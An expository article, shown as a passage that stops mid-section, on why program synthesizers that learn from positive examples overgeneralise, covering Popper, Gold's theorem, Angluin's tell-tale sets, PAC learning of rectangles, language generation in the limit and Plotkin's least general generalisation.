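# Overgeneralisation by program synthesizers that learn rules from positive examples

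## How a rule can fit every example and still be wrong

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of programs from a description of what they should do. In inductive synthesis, the description is a set of examples, and the synthesizer searches a space of candidate programs for one that fits them. Diaconu (2020), in *Learning functional programs with function invention and reuse*, describes Flash Fill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, as a noteworthy application. The user types a few names in the desired format, such as "Pooja Dhir" beside cells that contain "dhir" and "pooja", and Excel finds a small program that fills in the rest of the column.

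Positive examples alone rarely determine a single program. In *Introduction to Inductive Synthesis*, a university course lecture, Solar-Lezama (2018) imagines a user who wants the factorial function and supplies only the example factorial(6) = 720. A program that multiplies its input by 120 fits that example, and so does one that ignores its input and returns 720. Solar-Lezama distinguishes the problem of finding a program that matches the examples from the problem of knowing whether it is the one the user wanted. Better search methods have helped a great deal with the first problem. They also let designers exclude many undesirable programs from the search, but more than one program can still fit the examples.

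The intended rule is the rule the user has in mind. A positive example is a case that the intended rule accepts, or an input paired with its correct output. A negative example is a case that the intended rule rejects. A synthesizer overgeneralises when it returns a rule that accepts, or applies to, cases the intended rule excludes. This is a particular risk when all the examples are positive. Systems that learn to follow instructions from demonstrations, which pair an instruction with behaviour that carries it out correctly, can have the same problem. Such a system may learn the wrong requirement, or it may learn the right one but get its scope wrong. The scope of an instruction is the set of situations in which the person giving it intends it to apply.

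### The synthesis loop

*Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) introduced Popper, a synthesizer that learns logic programs. A logic program is a set of clauses, each with a conclusion on the left that holds whenever all the conditions on the right do. The user supplies the vocabulary for the conditions (for lists, this might be "head" for the first element, "tail" for everything after it, and "reverse") and limits the program's length. Together these fix the hypothesis space, the set of all rules the learner can express and consider.

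Popper then repeatedly generates a candidate program, tests it against the examples and, if the program fails, rules out other candidates that must fail for the same reason. It tries shorter programs first and stops at the first one that passes.

Cropper and Morel walk through a search for the rule "the last element of a list". The positive examples are that *a* is the last element of l-a-u-r-a and *e* the last element of p-e-n-e-l-o-p-e. The negative examples are that *m* is not the last element of e-m-m-a and *e* is not the last element of j-a-m-e-s. Popper tests three candidates before it finishes:

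| Candidate rule | laura, *a* (positive) | penelope, *e* (positive) | emma, *m* (negative) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first element | rejects | rejects | rejects | fails |
| The second element | accepts | accepts | accepts | fails |
| The first element of the reversed list | accepts | accepts | rejects | passes |

All three rules reject the pair of *james* and *e*, so that example doesn't distinguish between them. The rule in the middle row, "the second element", fits both positive examples because *laura* and *penelope* each have the same letter in second place as at the end. Only the *emma* example rules it out, so without the negative examples the loop would have stopped there. A preference for short programs would not have helped, because this rule and the correct one each have one conclusion and two conditions.

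A rule is consistent if it gives the right answer on every example supplied. (Logic-programming papers often call a rule "complete" if it accepts all the positive examples and "consistent" if it accepts no negative ones. Mitchell's (1997) textbook chapter, *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, more simply uses "consistent" for both together.) Usually several rules are consistent, and a learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one over another, namely the limits of its hypothesis space and its order of preference within that space.

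A learner needs some sort of bias. In Mitchell's running example, a learner has to work out on which days a friend enjoys his water sport. Six attributes, such as sky, wind and forecast, describe each day, which makes 96 possible days and 2⁹⁶ possible sets of days. If the learner can express every one of those sets, then for any day outside its examples, exactly half of the rules that fit the examples accept the day and half reject it, so the learner has no basis for an answer. A learner limited to plain conjunctions such as "sunny, with a strong wind" has only 973 possible rules, and it can start to generalise.

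When the hypothesis space is narrow, a single example is sometimes enough to find the correct program. Solar-Lezama defines a small language for list programs and gives one example, whose input is the numbers 1 to 8 and whose output is the same numbers in reverse order. The shortest program in that language that matches the example is the correct program for reversing a list. In Python or Haskell, infinitely many programs could match the same example.

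### A sorted list that need not be sorted

In the small language, the shortest consistent program happened to be right. *Inductive Synthesis of Inductive Heap Predicates* (Yang and Sergey, 2025) describes a case where the shortest consistent program is wrong and more examples of the same kind would not fix the problem.

Yang and Sergey want to generate formal descriptions of data structures automatically, for use in checking that programs are correct. Their raw material is a set of snapshots of computer memory. One such structure is the linked list, a chain of nodes in which each node stores a value and the address of the next node. In a sorted linked list the values also rise from one node to the next. The intended rule for a sorted list, with the names changed to make them readable, is this:

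```
sorted_list(Node, Values) :-
    nullptr(Node), empty(Values).

sorted_list(Node, Values) :-
    next(Node, Rest), value(Node, V),
    sorted_list(Rest, Others),
    insert(Others, V, Values),
    min_set(V, Values).     % absent from Popper's result
```

The first clause covers the empty list. The second covers all other lists. By this clause, a node starts a sorted list if it has a successor and a value V, the rest of the chain is itself a sorted list, the full set of values consists of V and the values in the rest of the chain, and V is the smallest value in the full set. Only the last condition, `min_set`, concerns order.

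Given only snapshots of sorted lists, Popper returns the same definition without the `min_set` line. This shorter definition covers all linked lists, sorted or not, and it is consistent with the examples because every sorted list is a linked list. Cropper and Morel measure a program's size by counting each conclusion and each condition as one unit, which gives the intended rule a size of nine and Popper's a size of eight. Popper tries all the programs of size eight before any of size nine, so it stops before it reaches the intended rule. It is designed to find the smallest program that fits the examples, and leaves out conditions that they don't require.

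Popper cannot return a rule that accepts everything, even though such a rule would be shorter still, because it restricts the form of its programs. Every clause must have at least one condition, and an optional setting requires every variable in the conclusion to appear among the conditions. These restrictions limit how empty a rule can be, but they do not affect whether the remaining conditions are the ones the user cared about.

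A single unsorted list, labelled as negative, would have ruled out Popper's shorter rule. Yang and Sergey's example is a chain that holds 2, then 1, then 3. At the first node, V is 2 and the full set of values is {1, 2, 3}. The smallest member is 1, so `min_set` fails and the intended rule rejects the chain. Popper's shorter rule has no such condition, so it accepts the chain. It is then inconsistent with the examples, and the search has to continue to longer programs. A negative example that differs from a positive one in a single feature that matters is called a near miss. Here the feature is the order of the values, since the chain stores the same three numbers as one of the sorted lists.

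One near miss is enough to get rid of this particular wrong answer. It is no guarantee that the next consistent rule will be the right one, and finding suitable negative examples is a problem in itself. (Yang and Sergey's own way out is to do without them and prefer the most specific rule that fits.)

### What a single positive example rules out

"Positive example" covers two rather different things, and they exclude different amounts.

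In the sorted-list case, each example is a member of a set. Learning that the chain 1, 2, 3 is a sorted list eliminates only the rules that reject this chain. Any rule that accepts this chain remains, even if it also accepts a thousand others.

If the intended rule is a function, with one correct output for each input, every input-output pair also implies a very large number of negative examples. If sorting [5,4] should give [4,5], then every other output for [5,4] is wrong. Mooney and Califf (1995), in *Induction of First-Order Decision Lists*, built a synthesizer around this observation and used it to learn the past tense of English verbs from pairs such as "act" and "acted". An earlier system, FOIL, needed explicit negative examples, and the obvious way to make them was to pair each verb with the other words in the training set. These examples helped little. Mooney and Califf point out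 that FOIL would very likely still accept a rule such as "the past tense is the verb plus some ending", because the training set seldom contains another word that begins with the verb and isn't its past tense. The rule fits most of the positive pairs and hardly any of the negative ones, but it is useless for producing the past tense of a new verb because it doesn't specify which ending to add.

One remedy is to assume output completeness, which means that the training set contains every correct output for each input that occurs in it. This holds automatically for a function, because each input has only one correct output. The synthesizer can then run a candidate rule on "ache" and count every output other than "ached" as an error, so no one has to list wrong answers such as "acheed" in advance.

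The assumption reaches only as far as the inputs in the training set, though. An input-output pair leaves other inputs completely open. Diaconu has a neat illustration, in which the user supplies two positive examples:

- [3,2,1] gives [1,2,3]
- [5,4] gives [4,5]

The user probably wants a program that sorts. But a program that reverses its input also produces both outputs, because both inputs happen to be in descending order, and reversing a descending list sorts it.

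Diaconu adds two negative examples that show the limits of an input-output pair. The first, that [5,4] should not give [5,4], is redundant because the positive example already fixes the output for [5,4], which rules out a program that returns its input unchanged. The second, that [1,3,2] should not give [2,3,1], concerns a new input and eliminates "reverse".

### The order from narrow to broad

In both cases, a wrong rule fits every example the user supplied. But the wrong rule relates to the intended one differently in each case, so eliminating it requires a different approach.

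Mitchell gives the definition. One rule is at least as general as another if it accepts every case the other accepts. In symbols, with h(x) = 1 when rule h accepts case x, rule g is at least as general as rule h if h(x) = 1 implies g(x) = 1 for every x. "Broad" and "narrow" are the plain words for the two directions. For linked lists, part of the order looks like this, from narrow to broad:

accept nothing → accept only the lists in the examples → accept sorted lists → accept linked lists → accept everything

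The order does not rank every pair of rules. In the water-sport example, "sunny" is broader than both "sunny with a strong wind" and "sunny with cool water". Neither of those two is broader than the other, because each accepts days that the other rejects, although both accept sunny days with a strong wind and cool water.

Mitchell traces how a series of examples changes the set of consistent rules by tracking the narrowest and broadest rules in it. At the start, the narrowest rule is "no day" and the broadest is "every day". The friend enjoys himself on a sunny, warm day with normal humidity, a strong wind, warm water and an unchanging forecast, so the narrowest rule widens to cover exactly that day. He enjoys himself again on a day that differs only in its high humidity, so the narrowest rule widens again, dropping the humidity condition. "Every day" is still the broadest rule after both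 examples. He then does not enjoy himself on a rainy, cold day, so "every day" is replaced by three narrower rules: "sunny", "warm" and "unchanging forecast". He enjoys the fourth day, which is sunny and warm with a changing forecast. This widens the narrowest rule again and eliminates "unchanging forecast", which does not cover that day. Six consistent rules remain.

A rule broader than the intended one accepts everything the intended rule accepts, including every correct positive example, so "every day" fits any number of enjoyable days. Likewise, a narrower rule rejects everything the intended rule rejects, so no correct negative example can contradict it. Cropper and Morel's system, Popper, uses the same logic to prune candidates. When a candidate misses a positive example, Popper discards the candidate's narrower versions, which must miss it too. When a candidate accepts a negative example,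 Popper discards the broader versions. Without negative examples, it cannot prune broader versions this way.

A wrong rule can therefore stand in three relations to the intended one:

| The wrong rule is | Example, if the intended rule is "sorted lists" | Can a positive example remove it? | Can a negative example remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too broad | all linked lists | never | yes |
| Too narrow | sorted lists of at most three values | yes | never |
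| Overlapping but different | lists that start with 1 | yes, for instance 2, 3, 4 | yes, for instance 1, 3, 2 |

A synthesizer undergeneralises when it returns a rule that fits the examples but rejects other cases the intended rule accepts. This is the opposite of overgeneralisation, but a rule that only partly overlaps the intended one makes both errors. For example, if the intended rule is "lists in ascending order", the rule "lists that start with 1" wrongly accepts 1, 3, 2 and rejects 2, 3, 4.

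"Reverse" is also an overlapping rule, and this is the only relation possible between two different functions defined on the same inputs. If we treat each function as a rule that accepts or rejects input-output pairs, then at any input where they disagree, each accepts a pair that the other rejects, so neither can be the broader rule. A user who wants sorting and gets "reverse" therefore doesn't strictly need a negative example. A third positive pair will rule out "reverse" as long as its input is not already in descending order, such as [1,3,2] with the output [1,2,3]. But if the user wants sorted lists and gets linked lists, every sorted list they add will also fit the wrong rule.

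## What positive examples can settle in principle

A different learner might have done better than Popper with the same sorted lists. E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) gave researchers a precise way to ask how much any learner could infer from positive examples.

### Gold's model

Gold was interested in how people learn to speak a language, and he treated a language as a set of strings. For present purposes, a language is the set of cases that a rule accepts, and the strings can encode cases of any kind. (Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, points out that a "sentence" in this model could even include a description of the situation in which someone uttered it.)

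The learner starts with a class of rules that includes the intended rule. A presenter shows it positive examples one at a time, in any order and with any number of repeats, but must eventually show every case the intended rule accepts. After each example the learner names a rule. It identifies the intended rule in the limit if, from some point on, it always names the same rule and that rule is correct. The learner gets no feedback on its guesses, and it need not be able to detect when it has reached the correct rule. A class is identifiable if a single learner succeeds on every rule in the class, whatever order the presenter chooses.

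Some classes are easy to learn from positive examples. A survey by Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, gives the class of all finite sets as an example. The learner guesses that the set contains exactly the cases it has seen so far. Once every member has appeared, this guess is correct and never changes.

The pair "sorted lists" and "linked lists" is identifiable too. A learner can guess "sorted lists" until it sees an unsorted one, then switch permanently to "linked lists". Popper fails on this pair because it tries the two rules in the opposite order. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) shows that any learner that keeps each rule until an example contradicts it fails in the same way if it tries a broader rule before the intended one.

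Success in the limit is a rather weak guarantee, though. Kleinberg and Mullainathan consider a similar pair, "all strings" and "strings of even length", and show that no fixed number of examples is enough to decide between them. The presenter can always supply as many strings of even length as the learner asks for, and these fit both rules. A learner that guesses the narrower rule will eventually be right, but if the broader rule is correct, it stays wrong until the presenter shows a string of odd length.

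### Gold's theorem

Gold proved that no learner can identify a class that contains every finite set of cases and at least one infinite set. The proof describes a presenter who can make any given learner fail. The infinite set is L, and its members are x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on.

1. The presenter shows x₁ again and again until the learner guesses the set {x₁}. If the learner never does, it has failed, because this endless repetition is a complete presentation of {x₁}, which is in the class.
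2. The presenter then shows x₂ repeatedly until the learner guesses {x₁, x₂}. A learner that never does so has failed on that set.
3. The presenter continues in the same way with x₃, x₄ and the rest.

If the process stalls at some stage, the learner has failed on a finite set. If it never stalls, the presenter shows every member of L and nothing else, so the whole sequence is a valid presentation of L. But the learner guesses a new finite set at every stage, so it never settles on L and fails on L instead.

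A learner that infers a broader rule L after some finite number of examples overgeneralises if the intended rule covers only those examples, while a learner that never infers L undergeneralises if L is the intended rule.

The proof assumes nothing about the learner's memory, computing power or preferences. Johnson stresses this in reply to writers who thought that children could escape the theorem by preferring simpler hypotheses, or by treating the absence of an expected sentence as evidence against it. Both kinds of child are still learners in Gold's sense, so the theorem applies to them too. Likewise, if a synthesizer's hypothesis space is not identifiable, no order of preference within that space will make it so, and the designer has to shrink the space. Even when the space is identifiable, as with sorted and linked lists, the order of preference can still prevent the synthesizer from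 identifying the right rule.

Positive examples can be enough to identify a rule even when the class contains an infinite language. Jha and Seshia (2014), in *Are There Good Mistakes?*, a paper on program synthesis, write that positive examples are never enough for a class that contains at least one infinite language over the same vocabulary as the others. This claim is too strong, because a class with only one rule is trivially identifiable, even if that rule accepts infinitely many cases. Jha and Seshia's next example is also an identifiable class, and every language in it is infinite.

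Johnson proves that no learner can identify a class of rules from positive examples if the class contains an endless chain of ever broader rules and a rule that accepts exactly the cases that at least one rule in the chain accepts. The class need not contain every finite set. "Sorted lists of at most one value", "sorted lists of at most two values" and so on form such a chain, and "sorted lists" is the rule that completes it. So if a synthesizer can express every length limit as well as no limit, no learner can identify its hypothesis space from positive examples.

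### Tell-tale sets

Dana Angluin's *Inductive Inference of Formal Languages from Positive Data* (1980) located the exact boundary. A tell-tale for a rule L is a finite set T of cases that L accepts, such that no rule in the class accepts all of T and is strictly narrower than L. In symbols, the class has no L′ with T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L. A class is identifiable if and only if every rule in it has a tell-tale. (If the learner has to be a computer program, it also needs a procedure for listing a tell-tale for each rule.)

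In the pair of list rules, any single unsorted list is a tell-tale for "linked lists".

Tell-tales are enough because a learner can go through the rules in order and guess the first one that fits every example so far and whose whole tell-tale has appeared. This learner never guesses a rule broader than the intended one, because the broader rule's tell-tale contains a case that the intended rule rejects, and that case never appears. Without such a case, the intended rule would be the narrower rule that the definition of a tell-tale forbids. Every other wrong rule rejects some positive example, and the learner rules it out when that example arrives.

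Tell-tales are also necessary. If a learner identifies L, there must be some finite run of examples from L after which no further examples from L can change its guess. Otherwise the presenter could present all of L in an order that makes the learner change its guess infinitely often. The examples in that run are a tell-tale for L. If a narrower rule in the class accepted all of them, the presenter could show the run and then all the narrower rule's examples, and the learner would wrongly keep guessing L.

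The rules "multiples of 1", "multiples of 2", "multiples of 3" and so on form a class that meets the condition. The single number *i* is a tell-tale for "multiples of *i*". If another rule "multiples of *j*" accepts *i*, then *j* divides *i* and the rule accepts every multiple of *i*, so it cannot be narrower than "multiples of *i*". The learner can guess the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen. After seeing 12 it guesses "multiples of 12", and if 30 comes next it guesses "multiples of 6". If that is the intended rule, no later example will change the guess.

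Jha and Seshia give a class that fails the condition, made by adding one rule to a class that meets it. They list all strings as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and each rule in the original class accepts every string except one. This class is identifiable, because the learner can guess that the exception is the earliest string it has not yet seen. But if we add the rule "accept every string", no learner can identify the enlarged class. Any finite set T of strings leaves out some string xᵢ, and the rule "everything except xᵢ" accepts all of T and is narrower than "everything", so "everything" has no tell-tale. However many positive examples arrive, the rule might have no exceptions or it might have one that the learner hasn't seen. If the learner also gets negative examples, it can guess "everything" until it sees a rejected string, which must be the exception.

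A small change to a hypothesis space can determine whether it is identifiable from positive examples. Lange and colleagues describe a result of Angluin's about a restricted kind of regular expression, the notation programmers use to search for patterns in text. These expressions are built by joining letters and marking parts to be repeated. The class is identifiable if "repeat" means "one or more times", because any given string belongs to only finitely many of the languages the expressions describe, but not if it means "zero or more times" and the alphabet has at least two letters.

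### Learning a rectangle

Gold's learner has unlimited time and must end up exactly right. In Leslie Valiant's theory of probably approximately correct learning, from the 1980s, the learner sees a limited number of random examples and only has to find, with high probability, a rule that is nearly right. Shafer's (2021) course notes, which share the title *Language Identification in the Limit* with Gold's paper, present the limitations of Gold's definition as a motivation for Valiant's.

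The standard example is a rule that accepts the points inside a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, such as the range of temperatures and humidities in which a warehouse can store a product. The positive examples are points drawn independently from an unknown distribution inside the rectangle. The learner returns the smallest such rectangle that contains them.

The tightest rectangle around the examples always lies inside the intended one, because the intended rectangle contains all the examples too. The learner's only possible error is therefore undergeneralisation. To bound that error, we can mark off a strip along the inside of each of the intended rectangle's four sides, just wide enough for a random positive point to land in it with probability ε/4. If at least one example falls in each strip, the tightest rectangle covers everything in the intended rectangle outside the strips,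 so it wrongly rejects a new positive point with probability at most ε.

The probability that *m* examples all miss a particular strip is (1 − ε/4)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm/4). There are four strips, so the probability of missing at least one of them is at most 4e^(−εm/4). This is no greater than δ if

m ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ).

Suppose the true rule is an axis-aligned rectangle in the plane, and the learner outputs the smallest such rectangle containing its positive examples. If the examples are drawn independently, (4/ε) ln(4/δ) of them are enough for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution. For an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, that is 176 positive examples. In *d* dimensions the rectangle has 2*d* sides, so 2*d* replaces both 4s in the formula.

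The method depends on there being a single tightest rule. Rectangles have one because the overlap of any two rectangles that contain the examples is a rectangle that also contains them. Natarajan's *On Learning Boolean Functions* (1987) shows that a learner can acquire a family of rules from a reasonable number of positive examples, without ever accepting a wrong case, if and only if the family is closed under intersection in this way and is not too rich.

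The "everything except one case" rules are not closed under intersection, since the overlap of two such rules has two exceptions. Suppose twenty yes-or-no attributes describe each case, giving 1,048,576 possible cases. After 1,000 positive examples, the exception could still be any one of more than a million cases, whereas a single negative example would identify it. Suppose also that half of the cases the learner will face later are the exception, and the other half are drawn evenly from the rest. A learner that accepts unseen cases gets the exception wrong every time, and one that rejects them gets nearly all the others wrong. Either way it errs about half the time, and no mixture of the two does appreciably better on average over the possible exceptions.

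Shvaytser's *A Necessary Condition for Learning from Positive Examples* (1990) gives a combinatorial condition that a class must meet to be learnable from a polynomial number of positive examples. Neither the majority function nor a neural network with a single threshold unit meets it.

### When the examples are random

A common objection to Gold's theorem is that it sets an unreasonably high standard of success and assumes a presenter who is trying to defeat the learner. Gold's learner has to get the language exactly right for every logically possible order of sentences. Johnson argues that a child has to cope only with normal surroundings, and may end up with a language that is very similar to the adults' but not identical. Johnson therefore doubts that the theorem has much to do with how children learn.

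The objection also applies to program synthesis, since users don't arrange their examples to be misleading. But Gold's standard is lenient in some ways. It allows any learner and sets no limit on time or examples, whereas a child learns in a few years and a spreadsheet user might supply three examples. Johnson notes that neither Gold's notion of learning nor the ordinary one implies the other.

Relaxing the requirement that a learner find exactly the right language does not obviously get around Gold's theorem if that change is made alone. *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics* (2021) measures how far a guess is from the right language and gives a simple measure under which a family of the kind in Gold's theorem becomes learnable. But it also notes that such measures, which rely on counting, are irrelevant to models of how people acquire language.

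Drawing examples at random, instead of letting a hostile presenter choose them, helps much more. James Horning's doctoral thesis, *A Study of Grammatical Inference* (1969), showed that a learner can identify a probabilistic context-free grammar, which assigns a probability to each sentence it generates, from randomly drawn sentences. A grammar that is too broad gives some probability to sentences that never appear, so their absence becomes stronger evidence against it as the sample grows.

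Horning's result assumes that the draws are independent, that sentences appear with the probabilities the intended grammar assigns to them, and that the learner has a prior probability for each grammar. The second assumption matters most. If the learner knows only that the examples come from *some* distribution over the accepted cases, a missing case might be one that the rule rejects or one that comes up once in a billion draws. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove limits in a model based on Gold's and note that these also hold for randomly generated data.

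Chater and Vitányi's *"Ideal Learning" of Natural Language* (2007) makes a much weaker assumption, that the examples come from some process whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The learner is an idealised predictor that no real computer could run. It averages over all such processes, giving each one a weight of at least about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

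The true process has a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, which limits how much the predictor can overgeneralise. The predictor's total expected loss relative to the true process is at most about K bits of log-probability, or 0.69K in natural logarithms. Whenever the predictor gives a probability of Δ to continuations that the true process never produces, it adds at least Δ to this loss, measured in natural logarithms. The expected sum of these probabilities over an endless stream of examples is therefore at most about 0.69K. For a process that takes 10,000 bits to describe, the limit is about 6,900 expected mistakes of this kind. The bound holds even if the predictor never identifies the right rule, but it does not determine when the mistakes will occur.

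### Producing valid cases without knowing the rule

Kleinberg and Mullainathan keep Gold's hostile presenter but ask the learner to produce new cases that the intended rule accepts, rather than to name the rule. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every case it produces is valid and has not yet appeared among the examples. They prove that a single algorithm can do this for every countable list of candidate rules, including lists for which no learner can identify the intended rule, as long as each rule accepts infinitely many cases. (Any list of computer programs is countable.)

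The algorithm considers one more candidate at each step. Of those considered so far, it keeps the ones that fit the examples and are at least as narrow as every earlier candidate that fits. These candidates, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan call "critical", form a nested sequence from broad to narrow. The algorithm then produces an unseen case from the last and narrowest of them.

Suppose the candidates, in order, are "all positive integers", "multiples of 3", "even numbers" and "multiples of 4", and the intended rule is "even numbers".

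| Step | New example | Narrowest critical rule | Number produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | all positive integers | 1 (invalid) |
| 2 | 8 | all positive integers | 1 (invalid) |
| 3 | 12 | even numbers | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | multiples of 4 | 20 |
| 5 | 2 | even numbers | 6 |

At step 4 the algorithm has the wrong rule but produces a valid number, because every multiple of 4 is even. The general proof also relies on the algorithm's rule being a subset of the intended one. Finitely many examples are enough to rule out every candidate that comes before the intended rule in the list and does not cover it. From then on, the intended rule is critical. Any critical rule further down the list is a subset of it, so the algorithm can safely draw from the last critical rule even though it cannot tell which rule is the intended one.

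The algorithm gives up breadth in exchange for validity. It may draw from smaller and smaller subsets of what the intended rule allows, and never produce most of it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the early, invalid outputs to hallucination in language models, and the later narrowness to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. They left open whether every valid generator has to give up breadth.

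Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that a large family of generators, including those that predict one token at a time, cannot combine validity with full breadth for most classes of languages. Such a generator's possible outputs would eventually match exactly what the intended rule accepts, so it would in effect have identified the rule, which Gold and Angluin showed to be impossible for those classes. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) also found in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* that generation with breadth is harder than generation alone.

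Weaker forms of breadth are possible. Kleinberg and Wei's *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) measures breadth by the density of the generator's outputs within the intended language, and gives an algorithm that keeps this density above zero. Peale, Raman and Reingold (2025) defined "representative" generation and, according to Karbasi and colleagues, showed that it is achievable for all countable collections. So a learner can produce a reasonable variety of valid cases from positive examples, but it usually cannot be sure of covering them all.

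### Detecting an overgeneral rule

Producing valid cases is easier than identifying the rule. Karbasi and colleagues studied whether checking somebody else's rule is also easier, using language models as the case. They let K be the set of true statements and G the set of statements that a model can produce. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. A detector sees positive examples from K, can ask whether any given statement is in G, and must eventually settle on the right verdict about whether the model hallucinates.

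If G is instead the set of cases a synthesizer's rule accepts, and K is the set the intended rule accepts, the detector must determine whether the synthesizer has overgeneralised. Karbasi and colleagues prove that the detector can do this from positive examples alone for exactly those classes of sets that are identifiable in the limit.

If an identification algorithm exists, a detector can run it and compare G with the algorithm's current guess on a growing list of cases. Once the guess is right, the comparison will eventually reach any invalid case in G. Conversely, if a detector exists, a learner can go through the candidate rules in order, discard those that reject an example, and run the detector on each of the others in place of G. The examples eliminate every wrong rule that isn't broader than the intended one, and the detector flags the broader ones. The learner guesses the first rule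 that passes both checks.

The paper's illustration of the theorem contains a mistake, which does not affect the theorem itself. The paper claims that no detector exists for the class "multiples of 1", "multiples of 2" and so on. But each of those rules has a tell-tale, so the class is identifiable and, by the paper's own theorem, a detector exists. It can compute the greatest common divisor of the examples and check whether G contains anything that this number does not divide.

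With negative examples, detection becomes possible for every countable class. The detector rejects G as overgeneral if it contains any case labelled negative, and otherwise passes it provisionally. Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training language models on human feedback. It does support using negative labels, but the proof assumes that every case in the domain eventually appears with a correct label, which is far more than any group of human raters could provide. When negative examples are limited, detection depends heavily on which ones the detector gets, as Popper's search with *emma* and *james* showed.

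## Preferring the shortest rule or the narrowest rule

Without negative examples, the synthesizer's order of preference decides which consistent rule the user gets. The two standard choices are to prefer the shortest consistent rule, as Popper does, or the narrowest. Preferring the shortest tends to produce rules that are too general, while preferring the narrowest tends to produce rules that are too specific.

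### What the shortest rule leaves out

The usual argument for short rules is that there are few of them, so one that fits many examples is unlikely to do so by luck. If rules can have enough clauses and conditions, some rule will fit almost any set of examples. But this argument assumes that a wrong rule could fail on any of the examples. An overgeneral rule cannot fail on positive examples because it covers all of them, so fitting them is no evidence for it.

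Newer versions of Popper tolerate some errors in the examples, so they score candidates instead of stopping at the first one that passes. *HyDI* (2026), which uses Popper to classify entries in a database of chemicals, gives the score:

cost = size + false negatives + false positives

Popper picks the rule with the lowest total of size, false negatives (positive examples the rule rejects) and false positives (negative examples it accepts). If all the examples are positive, no rule has any false positives. Adding a condition then raises the size by one and cannot reduce the false negatives, because a narrower rule rejects at least as many examples. So any condition the program could do without raises the total, even if it matters to the user.

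With this score, even a near miss may not be enough to make the intended rule win. In the sorted-list example, labelling one unsorted list as negative raises the score of Popper's shorter rule from eight to nine, which ties with the intended rule. A second unsorted list is needed to give the intended rule the lower score. *Efficient rule induction by ignoring pointless rules* (2025) avoids the tie by minimising misclassified examples first and comparing sizes only between rules that do equally well. *HyDI* multiplies false negatives and false positives by separate weights, so a user worried about overgeneralisation can give false positives a larger weight. That weight has no effect without negative examples, because there are no false positives to count.

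Designers can also rank programs by something other than length. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) compares two synthesizers that learn to find a repeated element in a list, such as the *r* in p-r-o-g-r-a-m. Metagol returns a short program that checks whether each element appears again in the rest of the list. Metaopt, which minimises the number of steps a program takes to run, returns a longer but faster program that sorts the list and compares neighbouring elements.

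### Generalising as little as possible

The opposite policy is to move away from the examples only as far as they require. Plotkin (1970), in *A Note on Inductive Generalization*, gave this idea a precise form. His example starts from the observation that this bit of iron melted when someone heated it to 419°C, and so did that one. (Iron actually melts at about 1,538°C. It is zinc that melts near 419°C, but the logic is the same.) As clauses, the two observations are:

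```
melted(bit1) :- iron(bit1), heated(bit1, 419).
melted(bit2) :- iron(bit2), heated(bit2, 419).
```

To generalise them, we line up the matching parts, keep whatever is identical and put a variable wherever they differ. The same pair of differing terms always gets the same variable. Here *bit1* faces *bit2* in all three places, so one variable is enough:

```
melted(X) :- iron(X), heated(X, 419).
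```

This is the least general generalisation of the two clauses. It covers both, and any other clause that covers both is at least as general. Here, one clause covers another if substituting terms for its variables gives all or part of the other clause. If each difference had its own variable, the rule would be that everything melts once there is some iron somewhere and something has reached 419°C. Plotkin's doctoral thesis, *Automatic methods of inductive inference*, shows that any two clauses have a least general generalisation when there is no background knowledge.

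The new clause keeps the number 419 because both pieces happened to reach that temperature, so it does not cover a piece of iron at 420°C. If we add a third piece that melted at 500°C, a variable replaces the differing temperatures, and the rule becomes "iron melts at any temperature". The rule goes from too narrow to far too broad in one step because this language can express one particular temperature or any temperature, but not "419°C or more".

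A larger vocabulary can make a narrower generalisation possible. *8.2 ILP*, a set of university lecture slides, starts with the clauses "X is a cuddly pet if X is fluffy and a dog" and "X is a cuddly pet if X is fluffy and a cat". "Dog" and "cat" don't match, so generalising directly drops both and gives the rule that anything fluffy is a cuddly pet. If the learner is also given the fact that dogs and cats are pets, it can add "pet" to both clauses before comparing them, which gives the narrower rule "X is a cuddly pet if X is fluffy and a pet".

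Recursive clauses cause more trouble. A natural generalisation of "if *a* is accepted, so is *a* + 2" and "if *b* is accepted, so is *b* + 1" is "if X is accepted, so is X + 1", which gives the first clause when applied twice. Plotkin's method can't find it, because no single substitution for X produces the first clause. The method treats *a* + 2 as (*a* + 1) + 1, matches *a* + 1 with *b*, and gives this pair a different variable from the pair *a* and *b*. The result is "if X is accepted, so is Y + 1", so once any number is accepted, the successor of every number is too. Yang and Sergey say that modern systems search through candidate rules instead of building them up from the examples because there is no suitable operation for recursive programs.

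A synthesizer that always prefers the narrowest rule will list its examples if it can. A program with one clause per example, each accepting only that example, fits the data, and no narrower program does. The hypothesis space has to exclude such programs. The tightest-rectangle learner generalises only because it must return a rectangle. Yang and Sergey allow each definition only two clauses, partly to stop the synthesizer from listing its examples. ShaPE, an earlier tool that they tested, returned four clauses for a type of tree that needs two.

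### How Sippy looks for the narrowest rule

Yang and Sergey built their tool, Sippy, on top of Popper and reversed its preference. They first had to decide how to define "narrowest", because a longer rule is not always narrower. For example, a definition of a list might require that inserting V into the other values gives a set T, and that inserting V into T gives the full set. The second insertion changes nothing, so this rule is just as broad as the plain linked-list rule, even though it is longer.

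Sippy therefore discards a clause whenever a shorter equivalent exists. It recognises equivalents using built-in facts about the conditions, for example that A < B and B < C together imply A < C. Yang and Sergey wrote 46 of these facts, covering 19 relations on numbers, sets and lists.

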